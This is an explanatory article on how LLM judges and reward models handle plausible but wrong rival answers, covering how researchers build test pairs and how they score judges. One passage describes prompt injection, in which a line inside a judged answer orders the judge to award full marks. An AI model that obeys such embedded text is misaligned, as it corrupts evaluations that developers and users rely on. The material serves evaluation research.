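# How LLM judges handle plausible but inferior rival answers

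## What a judge model does and how a wrong answer can beat a right one

A judge model is a large language model (LLM) that receives a question and one or more answers, usually written by other models, and scores them or picks the better one. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". It spread from 2023, when chatbots had begun to produce essays and advice, which have no answer key. Human graders can assess such text, but they are slow and expensive. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) puts the price of 1,000 comparisons at $300 from crowdworkers and $12 from a pool of prompted models. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE are also cheap, but they mostly count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which is a poor guide to an essay's quality.

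A judge model reads text and generates a verdict, but it doesn't have to check whether an answer is true. So a wrong answer that reads well can beat a right one. How easily this happens depends on the prompt, and how much it matters depends on what people do with the verdict.

### Prompts and formats

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the whole procedure in one line:

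$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow \mathcal{P}_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

Here $x$ is the material being judged, $C$ is the context around it (usually a prompt template), $\oplus$ joins the two, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the evaluation the model generates, which can be a number, a choice or a sentence.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains an early example of $C$. This template tells the model to act as an impartial judge and gives it a user's question and two answers, labelled A and B. The model must write a short explanation and then a verdict (A, B or a tie) in a fixed format that a program can read. The template also tells it to ignore the answers' length and order, and to consider their helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Accuracy is one of six criteria, and the template doesn't rank it above creativity.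 The paper uses a different template for mathematics, which names only correctness and helpfulness as criteria.

In pairwise judging, the judge compares two answers and picks the better one. In pointwise judging, it evaluates one answer at a time and accepts, rejects or scores it, often on a scale from 1 to 10. Listwise judging, which compares more than two answers at once, matters less here. Comparing every pair among $n$ models takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons per question, so 10 models need 45 and 100 models need 4,950. Pointwise scoring scales better, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it can miss small differences between two answers and that its scores may shift when the judge model changes. A pointwise judge can also reject every answer, whereas a pairwise judge has to pick a winner even when both answers are wrong, unless the prompt offers a "both bad" option, as some of the prompts that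 Gu and colleagues survey do.

Either format can include a reference answer, which the judge compares the candidates against. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this for factual questions on which the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. In the simplest version, the judge only decides whether two answers are the same. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses such an "equality checker" for its HLE-Diamond test of 1,000 questions. In reference-free judging, the judge has no reference answer and must work out what is correct on its own.

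Many current judges use something in between, a rubric of yes-or-no criteria. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes the rubric prompt for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work in which models write reports from thousands of source files. The judge doesn't receive those files, so the prompt instructs it to check whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed", and not to fail an item merely because it cannot open the source. This instruction is fair, but it allows a false citation to pass the check if it is well-formed.

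### What people use the verdicts for

The most visible use of pairwise verdicts is ranking models. Many verdicts are combined into a win rate or an Elo rating, a single number calculated from each model's wins and losses, as for players in chess. For the pairwise part of AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis gets each verdict from one of three judges: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Rankings can be accurate even when some of the individual verdicts behind them are wrong, because errors that affect all models about equally don't change the order. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) compared rankings built from pairwise comparisons with rankings by plain accuracy, on tasks with known right answers, and found strong agreement. This supports using pairwise comparisons for leaderboards, but it doesn't show that the individual verdicts are sound.

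In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to the same question and a judge picks the one the user will see. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test built from the real work of professionals in 44 occupations, did this with four samples from GPT-5 and a GPT-5 judge. Anthropic has described similar experiments, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling*, in which a second copy of Claude or a learned scoring function chooses among several lines of reasoning. If the judge picks a persuasive wrong answer, the user gets it even if the model also wrote a right one.

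The remaining use is training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that its answers earn more reward, and a judge can supply the reward. More often the job falls to a reward model, a language model trained on preference data to give any answer a numerical score. The data consist of questions $x$, each with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, and the usual training loss for one pair is

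$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(R(x, y_c) - R(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $R$ is the score and $\sigma$ squeezes the difference into a number between 0 and 1, read as the probability that the chosen answer wins. The loss falls as the chosen answer pulls ahead. Truth does not appear anywhere in the formula. If the people or models who labelled the data liked long answers, the reward model learns to like them too. A prompted judge differs in that it writes its verdict in words, but the two are converging, and both can be misled in much the same way.

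### Rival answers

A rival answer, also called a distractor, is a plausible answer that is wrong or worse than the correct one it competes with. The simplest case is a wrong final answer. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, two models had to total the price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which is $280. One answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4, as the judge, wrote out the sum as 100 + 90 + 90, gave the total as 295, and declared the second model correct. When the researchers asked GPT-4 the same question on its own, it answered 280. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and current models should find this sum trivial, but the example shows that a candidate's wrong figure can end up in a judge's working even when the judge is able to solve the problem.

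A rival can also reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 reasoning traces from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found flawed reasoning behind 50 to 69% of their correct final answers. The share depends on the cutoff (the paper counts a trace as flawed if it scores below 0.8 on the paper's own quality measure), so these figures show only that the problem is common in small models. Checking the final answer cannot catch such a rival, so the judge has to check the steps. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) prompts the judge to look for guessing, skipped steps, misused theorems and errors of logic or arithmetic, even when the result is right. Judges may not actually do this checking, however. *C2-Faith* (2026) altered single steps in chains of reasoning and examined what the judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote about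 them. When the judge missed an alteration, it tended to say that the step "directly follows" from what came before, so it may have accepted the step because it sounded plausible.

A rival can also be a fluent answer to a different question. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) produced such rivals by taking a question similar to the original and using a stronger model's answer to it. Everything in such an answer may be true and well put, but it isn't what the user asked for, and a judge that pays more attention to the answer than to the question will miss this.

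All of these differ from prompt injection, which is text that gives the judge orders, such as a line inside an answer telling it to award full marks. Prompt injection works because the judge treats material it should evaluate as instructions. Gu and colleagues accordingly discuss adversarial robustness separately from bias. A developer can try to remove or isolate injected commands, but this doesn't work on a rival answer, which contains only claims about the question that the judge has to check.

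### Three answers about Schrödinger's cat

An example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a test set for reward models, shows how little it can take for a wrong answer to beat a right one. The question concerns Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat shares a sealed box with a radioactive atom and counts as both alive and dead until someone looks. The scores are from URM-LLaMa-3-8B, a reward model with 8 billion parameters.

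| Answer | Content | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | One sentence: the cat illustrates quantum superposition | 4.48 |
| Wrong | The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" | 4.47 |
| Wrong and longer | The wrong sentence plus a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" | 4.66 |

The sentence goes on to describe superposition, in which one system is in two states at once. Entanglement links several particles so that the state of one affects another. Swapping the terms makes the answer wrong but lowers its score by 0.01 points, while the extra clause raises the score by 0.19 points even though it adds no information about either term.

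The loss formula converts these score gaps into probabilities. If the scores are on its scale (a reward model trained in some other way need not follow it), the correct answer has a 50.2% probability of beating its one-word variant and a 54% probability of losing to the longer wrong answer. Both probabilities are close to even, but best-of-three sampling takes the highest score however small the margin, so the user reads that Schrödinger's cat is about entanglement.

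A physicist might dispute the label "wrong", since the usual mathematical treatment entangles the fates of the cat and the atom. But the longer answer contains the same possible error as the shorter one and scores higher only because of its padding. One example chosen for illustration can't show how often this happens, but it does show both weaknesses together. The score barely responds to a change in meaning, and it responds a good deal to surface quality, that is, to length, formatting, fluency, tone and anything else that can change while correctness stays the same.

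### Why agreement with people does not settle it

The obvious way to check a judge is to compare its verdicts with human ones, and early judges did well by this measure. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts, most of them graduate students, in 85% of the cases where neither side declared a tie. The experts agreed with each other in 81% of such cases.

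The human judgments used to test LLM judges are themselves inconsistent. Once ties count, agreement between the MT-Bench experts falls to 63%. In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues found that a single crowdworker matched the majority of three others 66% of the time. Zeng and colleagues compare both figures with a chance level of 50%. That is right for AlpacaFarm, where graders had two options, but MT-Bench graders had three, and its own table gives chance as 33%. Rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, agreement is about 0.45 for MT-Bench and 0.32 for AlpacaFarm. The two studies measured slightly different things, so the comparison is rough, but in both, people often disagreed about which answer, if either, was better. Better-qualified graders still disagree. In GDPval, where professionals spent over an hour on an average comparison, Patwardhan and colleagues report 71% agreement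 between experts and 66% between experts and an automated grader.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because in many pairs neither answer is better and people differ in taste. When Zeng and colleagues used only pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't, expert agreement rose to 94%.

A bias that judges and human annotators share is more worrying, because it raises their agreement. Both the crowdworkers and the simulated annotators in AlpacaFarm preferred longer answers. The human annotators rated a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters above ChatGPT, with win rates of 55% and 53% against the same opponent. Dubois and colleagues think this was probably because they had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. Without the limit, and with a slightly different set of simulated annotators, ChatGPT won 89% of its comparisons and the small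 model won 44%. A judge that copied such annotators perfectly would agree with them 100% of the time and still favor padded answers.

People may also change their votes to match the judge's. When a human vote on MT-Bench differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the voter GPT-4's explanation. Voters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanations may have contained points the voters had missed, or they may have persuaded voters by being well written, as answers can. The agreement figures can't show which of these happened.

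### What makes an answer inferior

To say that a judge chose wrongly, then, we need a standard other than the popular vote. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), a test set for judges, proposes a strict order. The judge should check first whether an answer follows the instruction, then whether it is factually and logically correct, and only then whether people would like its style. A later criterion counts only when the answers tie on the earlier ones, so better style cannot make up for an error.

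Their example is the question "What is the capital of Spain?" The answer "Barcelona" is false, but it ranks above "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't address the question. "Madrid" ranks above both. Checking relevance first and correctness second also sorts out the rivals described above. A fluent answer to a different question fails the first check, and a wrong final answer fails the second. A right answer with faulty reasoning also fails the second if the judge has to assess the reasoning. All three answers about Schrödinger's cat address the question, and the one with "superposition" wins on correctness, so the judge doesn't need to compare their length.

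A ranking by harm would put "1+1=2" above "Barcelona", since "Barcelona" may mislead somebody and "1+1=2" only wastes a moment, but "Madrid" would still come first. The order is harder to apply to work in which correctness comes in degrees and presentation is part of the job. The experts in GDPval judged Claude Opus 4.1 the best model overall, with particular strength in formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was particularly strong on accuracy. It would be strange to say those experts were fooled, because a client who orders a slide deck has asked for something presentable, so layout is partly a matter of following the instruction. The order works best for questions with a checkable answer, which is why Tan and colleagues took theirs from exams, logic puzzles and contests in mathematics and programming.

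## Building test pairs with a convincing wrong answer

To test a judge, researchers need hard pairs, in which a correct answer and a rival to the same question are difficult to tell apart. The rival must also be certainly worse, and these two requirements conflict. "1+1=2" is certainly a bad answer to a question about Spain's capital, but no judge will fall for it. The closer a rival comes to passing for correct, the more likely it is that the rival is correct or that experts would disagree about it. Methods for making hard pairs differ mainly in where the rival comes from.

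### A rough right answer against a polished wrong one

LLMBar, the test set of Zeng and colleagues, contains 419 pairs. They selected and corrected 100 of these from existing preference data and built the other 319 to mislead a judge. The largest group of misleading pairs, called Neighbor, has 134 and uses the rivals described earlier, fluent answers to a different question. For an instruction $I$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, a program first looks up a similar instruction $I'$ in the same dataset:

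$$I' = \underset{I'' \in \mathcal{D},\ \mathrm{sim}(I, I'') < \epsilon}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{sim}(I, I'')$$

Here sim measures how close two instructions are in meaning, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that a model computes from text), and $\epsilon$ is a cap on that similarity. The formula picks $I'$, the instruction closest to $I$ that is still below the cap. A weak model, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, then answers $I$. The rival is the dataset's own answer to $I'$, written by a stronger model or a human.

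One instruction is to find the surface area of a cube with side 4. The neighboring instruction is to explain how to calculate the surface area of any cube, and its stored answer does this in two sentences and gives the formula $6s^2$. The small model incorrectly answered "144" to the first instruction, so the researchers changed it by hand to "96". The finished pair consists of "96" and the general explanation, which never gives the number the user wanted.

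If the similarity cap is too high, the neighboring question is nearly the same as the original and the rival answers both, while a cap that is too low makes the rival obviously off topic. For another 92 pairs, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 write the neighboring question instead, for example by turning "smaller fish to fry" into "bigger fish to fry". This gives more control but less variety, since GPT-4 mostly swapped one phrase for a related one. The new question can also be too close to the original. GPT-4 rewrote a question about why we feel remorse for immoral actions as one about why we feel guilt for unethical behavior, and a good answer to either would also answer the other.

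These pairs are easy to make, but they mainly test relevance. The division of labor also means that the rougher answer is usually the right one, so a judge that simply preferred plain answers would do well on Neighbor without understanding them. Tan and colleagues add that if a weaker model writes the rival answer, its mistakes may be too easy to spot, and that a judge may recognize and favor answers from its own model.

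### One model sampled many times

JudgeBench avoids these problems by taking both answers from the same model. Tan and colleagues started from difficult questions with known answers, sampled several responses to each from GPT-4o, and graded them automatically. They kept only the questions that had both right and wrong responses, and took one of each to form a pair.

The result is 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge (from college-level exam questions), 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. One model wrote every response, so the style is uniform. The right responses average 562 tokens (word pieces) and the wrong ones 561, so a judge gains nothing overall by preferring long answers. The errors are also real mistakes that a capable model made while trying to answer correctly, the kind a judge will see in best-of-N sampling.

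The method discards most questions. Of 1,400 exam questions, only 347 drew both right and wrong responses from GPT-4o, and only 233 did from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A newer model that gets nearly every question right would leave even fewer, so the questions have to get harder as the generator improves. The method also needs an answer key, which rules out essays and advice. With multiple-choice questions, a lucky guess is still marked correct.

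Tan and colleagues justify the design on the assumption that a model that cannot answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) offers newer evidence that qualifies this. It asked models to write as people of a given period between 1831 and 1930 would have written, then showed each reasoning model its own failed answers next to the authentic text. The models picked the authentic text 71 to 84% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The researchers suggest that pastiche may be unusually easy to recognize, but the result means that inconsistent answers do not guarantee a hard pair.

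### A flaw planted in a good answer

A more direct method is to take a correct answer and make it wrong by changing a number, swapping a name or inserting a "not". The wrong answer about Schrödinger's cat in the previous section differs from the right one by a single word. Because the tester knows exactly what the error is, they can grade the judge on whether it found that error.

According to *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the weakness of this method is that a judge who sees both versions can find the one place where they differ and ignore the rest. A pointwise judge, which sees only one version, can't do this. Writing the two texts independently doesn't solve the problem, because if only the bad text contains a situation in which the flaw could occur, the judge can learn to look for that situation instead of the flaw.

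Tang and colleagues therefore write two separate conversations between a user and an assistant, based on the same document, and give the assistant the same difficulty in both. If the planned flaw is a made-up answer, for example, the user in both conversations asks something that the document doesn't cover. In one the assistant admits this, and in the other it invents an answer. The seven types of flaw also include contradicting an earlier turn, forgetting an early instruction and refusing a question that the document does answer. An outline specifies in advance which turn will contain the flaw and that this turn must match the others in tone and length.

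A generator does not always follow such a plan, so a verifier model checks each pair. It first checks that the outline makes sense, then that the conversations follow it with the flaw in the right turn and nowhere else, and finally that the document supports every other factual claim. The verifier is given the intended answer, so its task is easier than the judge's. Of 1,200 planned pairs, 821 passed. The check on factual claims removed 210 and the check on the outline only 6, so unplanned errors were more common than bad plans.

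GPT-5.5 wrote and verified these conversations, and it came second among 21 judges. When Tang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write the pairs instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 judges kept almost the same order. Tang and colleagues call this self-preference, but a preference for its own writing would not help a model choose between two conversations that it wrote. It seems more likely that a model is good at recognizing the kinds of flaws it plants.

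JudgeBench has the opposite bias. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right answer in 64.3% of the pairs from GPT-4o but in only 44.8% of the pairs that Tan and colleagues built from its own responses. GPT-4o was also less accurate on the Claude pairs, but by less than 3 points. This may be because a model tends to judge its own unintended mistakes to be correct, whereas it planted the flaws in RankJudge on purpose. In both benchmarks, a judge's score on pairs from its own model is not comparable with other judges' scores.

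### Asking for an answer that looks right

Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write answers that resembled a correct response as much as possible without being helpful. Most of its answers were either correct or obviously wrong. In one obviously wrong answer, to the question of why 4/16 equals 1/4, it wrote that the number 4 was playing hide and seek in the fraction. After filtering and review, 47 pairs remained.

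Some of the surviving pairs are debatable. One instruction is to write a sentence that reflects the order of the numbers 1 to 8. The preferred answer lists them "in ascending order", and the rival describes a sequence running from the smallest number to the largest. The rival is vaguer, but it arguably follows the instruction.

Models newer than GPT-4 follow such requests more reliably, but their wrong answers aren't necessarily convincing. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write answers that contradict a given text, and 98.8% of them were well formed. Yet a majority vote of three judges, who also saw the text, picked the right answer every time. The prompt asked only for a wrong answer and not for a subtle one, so the result reflects how reliably the model follows instructions more than how well it can write a convincing wrong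 answer.

There is also some evidence that a stronger model can be worse at writing convincing wrong answers. Lee, Kim and Jo (2025), in *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction*, gave 15 students 40 computer science questions whose wrong options came from different models. Students chose GPT-4o's wrong options 45 times, the older GPT-3.5's 82 times, and those of a small model the researchers had trained to write tempting options 86 times. The sample is small, but perhaps training a model hard to be correct makes it worse at predicting other people's mistakes.

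### Choosing wrong answers by plausibility

Another way is to generate many wrong answers and keep the most plausible. In *Wrong Answers Can Also Be Useful*, Mozafari, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) present PlausibleQA, a dataset of 10,000 factual questions with ten wrong answers each. They used LLaMA-3.3-70B to write the wrong answers, prompting it to suppose that it did not know the correct answer, to leave that answer out, and to rate each of its ten suggestions from 0 to 100.

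These ratings were crude, often multiples of 5, so the researchers also had the model compare the ten answers two at a time. Ten answers make 90 ordered pairs, or 900,000 comparisons over the whole dataset, and the model made each one three times, with the majority deciding. Statistical models then turned the wins and losses into scores. The simplest of them, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each answer $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ such that

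$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i + \theta_j}$$

and finds the strengths that best fit the results. A tester can then set the difficulty by taking rivals from the top or the bottom of the list. When Mozafari and colleagues asked five language models whether particular wrong answers were correct, the models accepted the more plausible ones more often, so the scores do measure something relevant to judging.

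On 500 pairs of wrong answers, the model's scores picked the same answer as more plausible as the majority of three people did 79% of the time, but only 69% on the hardest items, where guessing would give 50%. Predicting which wrong answers people find tempting is difficult for experts too. Using Lee and colleagues' data on which wrong options students chose, two professors identified the more popular of two options in 72% of 60 cases, and GPT-4o did so in 64% of a larger set. Wrong answers that tempt students also may not mislead a judge model. Underwood and colleagues warn that wrong answers may be especially likely to mislead the model that wrote them, and LLaMA both wrote and rated the wrong answers in PlausibleQA.

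The dataset has two other limits. Its correct answers average 1.35 words, so it can test whether a judge accepts a wrong fact but not whether good prose affects its verdict. Its automatic filters check for duplicates, valid ratings and a full set of ten, but not for truth, so when a question has several right answers, a "wrong" answer may be a correct one missing from the answer key.

### Keeping only the pairs that fool a judge

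These methods all produce many easy pairs. A common remedy is adversarial filtering, which means running some judges on the pairs and keeping the ones they get wrong. Zeng and colleagues ran four ChatGPT-based judges on each pair with the answers in both orders, which gave eight votes, and discarded the pair if most votes were right.

This makes the test circular for the judges that did the filtering. If the eight votes were independent coin tosses, about 64% of the candidates would survive, and the coin would have been right in only 39% of its votes on the survivors. It would seem to do worse than chance only because of how the tester picked the pairs. On a second run the coin would return to 50%, but a model that answers the same way each time would repeat its low score. Zeng and colleagues accordingly note that their set is harder on judges based on ChatGPT. Other judges are less affected,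 though models that share training data or a developer may also share mistakes.

Filtering also raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose that 3% of 1,000 pairs have the wrong answer marked as correct, and that a judge identifies the better answer 90% of the time. It will disagree with the label on 97 of the 970 sound pairs and on 27 of the 30 faulty ones. If the tester keeps only the disagreements, 22% of the remaining labels are wrong. If the judge is right 97% of the time, half of the remaining labels are wrong. A test built from judges' errors therefore becomes less trustworthy as the judges improve. For example, the cube pair passed the filter while its "correct" answer was still 144, so the ChatGPT judges that rejected that answer may have been right.

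RankJudge provides evidence of the same effect. Tang and colleagues dropped the pairs on which all judges agreed, since these can't help rank the judges, and examined 120 of the remaining 703 by hand. They found 17 with a faulty or ambiguous label, mostly among the pairs the judges found hardest. A small model they trained on the hardest fifth also did less than half as well as one trained on the easiest three fifths. The researchers therefore removed the 17 pairs and then the hardest 5% of the rest (34 pairs). Some problems probably remain, since at the same rate the 583 unexamined pairs would contain about 80 doubtful labels. Many of these may be harmless, because "ambiguous" here means that people could dispute the type of flaw, but not which conversation is better.

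Building a hard subset independently of judges' errors avoids the circularity. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses 245 pairs that at least one of seven judges got wrong, and another 139 that a model made harder without reference to any judge's errors. The model added a small flaw to the right answer and true statements to the wrong one. A judge that does badly on both sets has a real weakness, but if it does badly only on the first, the way those pairs were selected may be the cause.

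### Checking the labels

Where an answer key or a set of program tests exists, software can do most of the checking, but it makes mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that their grading scripts had marked some correct responses as wrong because of minor formatting differences. A judge tested on a pair built from such a response would lose credit for being right, or gain credit for noticing the odd format. They therefore had GPT-4o-mini extract and grade each final answer again, regardless of format, and discarded every response on which the two methods disagreed. They checked the disagreements by hand and confirmed that formatting was the cause.

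Without an answer key, somebody has to read the pairs. LLMBar examined every pair by hand and found problems that automatic checks would miss. One instruction asked for a single yes-or-no question, and the candidates were "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?" The existing dataset marked the first as better, but that preference is purely a matter of taste, so the pair was discarded. Another instruction asked for an "inverted" version of "The trees were covered with snow", which could mean a negation or a change of word order. LLMBar rewrote the instruction to ask for a "syntactic inversion" and supplied the correct answer "Covered with snow were the trees."

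A reviewer has to check both answers in a pair, because the rival may be right, as with remorse and guilt, and the supposedly correct answer may be wrong, as with the cube. A second expert can help by judging a sample without seeing the labels. For LLMBar, authors who had not built the pairs judged 80 of them this way, which produced its 94% agreement figure.

### When the rivals are broken

A pair can also have a more basic flaw, where one answer barely counts as an answer. Ballı's paper describes how this flaw produced a false finding that looked solid.

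The study compared judges in Turkish and English. For each Turkish passage, a model wrote one faithful answer and one that contradicted the text, and three judges had to pick the faithful one. When DeepSeek wrote the wrong answers, the judge GLM-5.2 was right 64% of the time, compared with 96% on an English test set. The gap appeared with 50 items and held with 500. GLM's developers had reported little training data in languages other than Chinese and English, which could explain the gap. But when Ballı had Gemini write the wrong answers instead, GLM's accuracy rose to 100%. GLM therefore seemed to have trouble with DeepSeek's wrong answers in particular.

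The real cause was that the program limited both the judges' verdicts and DeepSeek's answers to five tokens, which is enough for "A" or "B" but not for a paragraph. When Ballı finally read the raw text, 81% of the rivals were the beginning of a pleasantry such as "Of course", 12% were identical to the correct answer, and the rest were other fragments. The correct answers in this set also averaged about two words, so the limit seems to have cut them off too. Gemini's answers went through different code without this limit. With the limit raised to 300 tokens, GLM scored 100% on DeepSeek's rivals as well.

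Very short answers distorted a second result rather than creating it. When answers were one or two words long, DeepSeek, as a judge, seemed biased against those with a bullet point in front. When answers were 16 words or longer, it chose the bulleted version 81% of the time.

Ballı explains the episode with a term from software engineering. A test oracle is a mechanical way to decide whether an output is correct. If a fixed rule creates the wrong answer, for instance by changing the first number in a sentence, the tester has an oracle for free, because a program can compare the two strings and see whether the change took place. Ballı tried this on 50 sentences after sabotaging 20 of the edits, and the comparison caught all 20. Answers that a model writes freely have no such rule to check against. (Rule-made errors have their own drawbacks, since they can sound unnatural and cover only the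 mistakes that somebody thought of.)

The paper's remedy is to read 15 to 20 raw items for each combination of generator, language and prompt before computing any statistics. To have probability $C$ of seeing at least one faulty item when a share $p$ of them is faulty, a tester needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

items. For 99% confidence, this means 13 items if 30% are faulty and 44 if 10% are. Twenty items are therefore plenty for a broken pipeline but not for occasional wrong labels. At a fault rate of 3%, the formula gives 152.

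Ballı concludes that only reading could have exposed the fault, which seems too strong. A string comparison would have found the rivals that were identical to the correct answer. Ballı had also already noticed that DeepSeek's rivals averaged two words and Gemini's about 45, but worked the difference into a theory about the judge instead of checking the data. The paper does recommend reporting lengths and duplicates, and both checks take almost no effort.

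### A procedure for building a test set

1. Choose questions like those the judge will face, with a checkable answer where possible.
2. Sample each question several times from one model and pair a right response with a wrong one. If there is no answer key, plant a known flaw, and stage the same difficulty in both answers if the judge will see them together.
3. Use at least two generators, report the results for each separately, and leave out any judge's results on pairs from its own model.
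4. Run the cheap checks: cut-off outputs, identical answers, and average length for each generator, language and prompt.
5. Read 20 raw pairs for each of these combinations before running any judge.
6. Grade every answer by two methods and discard disagreements. In a set of a few hundred pairs, have an expert read them all, and have a second expert label a sample blind.
7. For a harder subset, choose or edit pairs without looking at the errors of the judges under test. If other judges do the filtering, check the labels of the survivors again and report them apart from the rest.

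## Scoring a judge on these pairs

The simplest score is pairwise accuracy, the share of hard pairs in which the judge picks the correct answer. Guessing gives 50%. A judge that always picks the first answer also scores 50% if the correct answer comes first in half of the pairs, but it scores 100% if the correct answer always comes first. An early version of *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much judges depend on prompt wording, always put the correct answer first, and most judges got a perfect score that reflected only this ordering.

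### Order swapping and strict scoring

The usual remedy is order swapping, in which the judge sees every pair twice with the answers exchanged. The tester can then average the accuracy over both orders, or count a pair only if both verdicts are right. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) defines the strict score as

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{x \in P} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{V}(x) = V^*(x) \wedge \hat{V}(\bar{x}) = V^*(\bar{x})\big]$$

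where $P$ is the set of pairs, $x$ is a question with its two answers, $\bar{x}$ is the same with the answers exchanged, $\hat{V}$ is the judge's verdict and $V^*$ is the right one. The bracket is 1 if both verdicts are right and 0 otherwise.

The two ways of counting have different chance levels. For a judge that never declares a tie, they are:

| What the judge does | Average over both orders | Strict score |
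|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin for every verdict | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the first answer | 50% | 0% |
| Picks the same answer in both orders, without regard to correctness | 50% | 50% |

For example, the last row describes a judge that always prefers the longer answer on a test set where length is unrelated to correctness.

When a judge contradicts itself on a pair, one verdict is right and the other is wrong, so its average accuracy equals its strict score plus half the share of contradictory pairs. A tester needs more than one of these numbers, because consistency also counts the pairs a judge gets wrong in both orders. On the main test set in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 80.9% of pairs, but it was right in both orders on only 61.0% and wrong in both on 19.9%. It contradicted itself on the other 19.1%, for an average accuracy of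 about 71%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong in both orders on only 1.6%.

Contradictions can be very common. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and found contradictory verdicts on 25% of them for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and 76% for Llama 3 8B. A judge that chose between the two answers by coin flip would contradict itself on about 50%.

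### Scores below 50%

A strict score below 50% can come from position bias or frequent ties rather than a preference for wrong answers. When Tan and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, a small model, on JudgeBench with a short prompt, it scored 7.43%. It picked the first answer in 624 of its 700 verdicts, so it could have chosen the same answer in both orders on at most 76 of the 350 pairs. With a longer prompt that allowed ties, the same model declared a tie 618 times and scored 6.57%. Different faults produced these similar scores, and neither score is much evidence of whether the model can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

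The treatment of ties also changes the score expected by chance. Tan and colleagues count a pair as correct if one verdict is right and the other is a tie, but not if both are ties. Under this rule, a judge that chose at random between A, B and a tie would score 33%. Tan and colleagues also count unreadable verdicts as errors, and one of their fine-tuned judges produced many of these, for example replying "10/10" when asked which answer was better.

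*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* gives a less extreme example, using GPT-4o-mini on the same 350 pairs. The model's strict score was 35.7%, but its average accuracy over both orders was 60.7% on the knowledge questions and 52.0% on the reasoning questions. It was a weak and unstable judge, but it still picked the right answer more often than the wrong one on those questions. If a judge always gives a readable verdict, an average accuracy clearly below 50% would be evidence of a real preference for wrong answers. It is therefore best to report both scores, along with the share of ties and unreadable verdicts.

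How much a judge's contradictions matter depends on what it is used for. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), six small models ranked school texts and student essays that humans had rated. The models contradicted themselves mostly on texts of similar quality, where a wrong verdict barely changes the ranking. Gemma 3 4B was consistent on only 22% of the pairs of school texts and GPT-5.4 nano on 78%, yet their rankings matched the human one about equally well. Across all the models and both collections, consistency on pairs with a large quality gap predicted a good ranking (correlation 0.90), while consistency on close pairs did not (0.25, which could be chance). So contradictions on close pairs are a poor reason not to use a judge for a leaderboard. They matter more in best-of-N sampling, where a single verdict can decide what the user sees.

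### Scoring one answer at a time

A pointwise judge can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one, and these mistakes need separate counts. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, use the standard measures:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{correct answers accepted}}{\text{all correct answers}} \qquad \text{TNR} = \frac{\text{wrong answers rejected}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

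The true positive rate (TPR) measures only how often a judge accepts correct answers, and the true negative rate (TNR) measures only how often it rejects wrong ones, so a judge can get 100% on either by accepting or rejecting everything. Balanced accuracy is their average, $\frac{1}{2}(\text{TPR} + \text{TNR})$, and a judge that accepts everything gets 50% on it. Plain accuracy is less safe, because the same judge gets 90% if 90% of the answers are correct. It also gets an F1 score of 0.95 on those answers, because F1, a common summary in machine learning, doesn't count wrong answers that the judge rejects.

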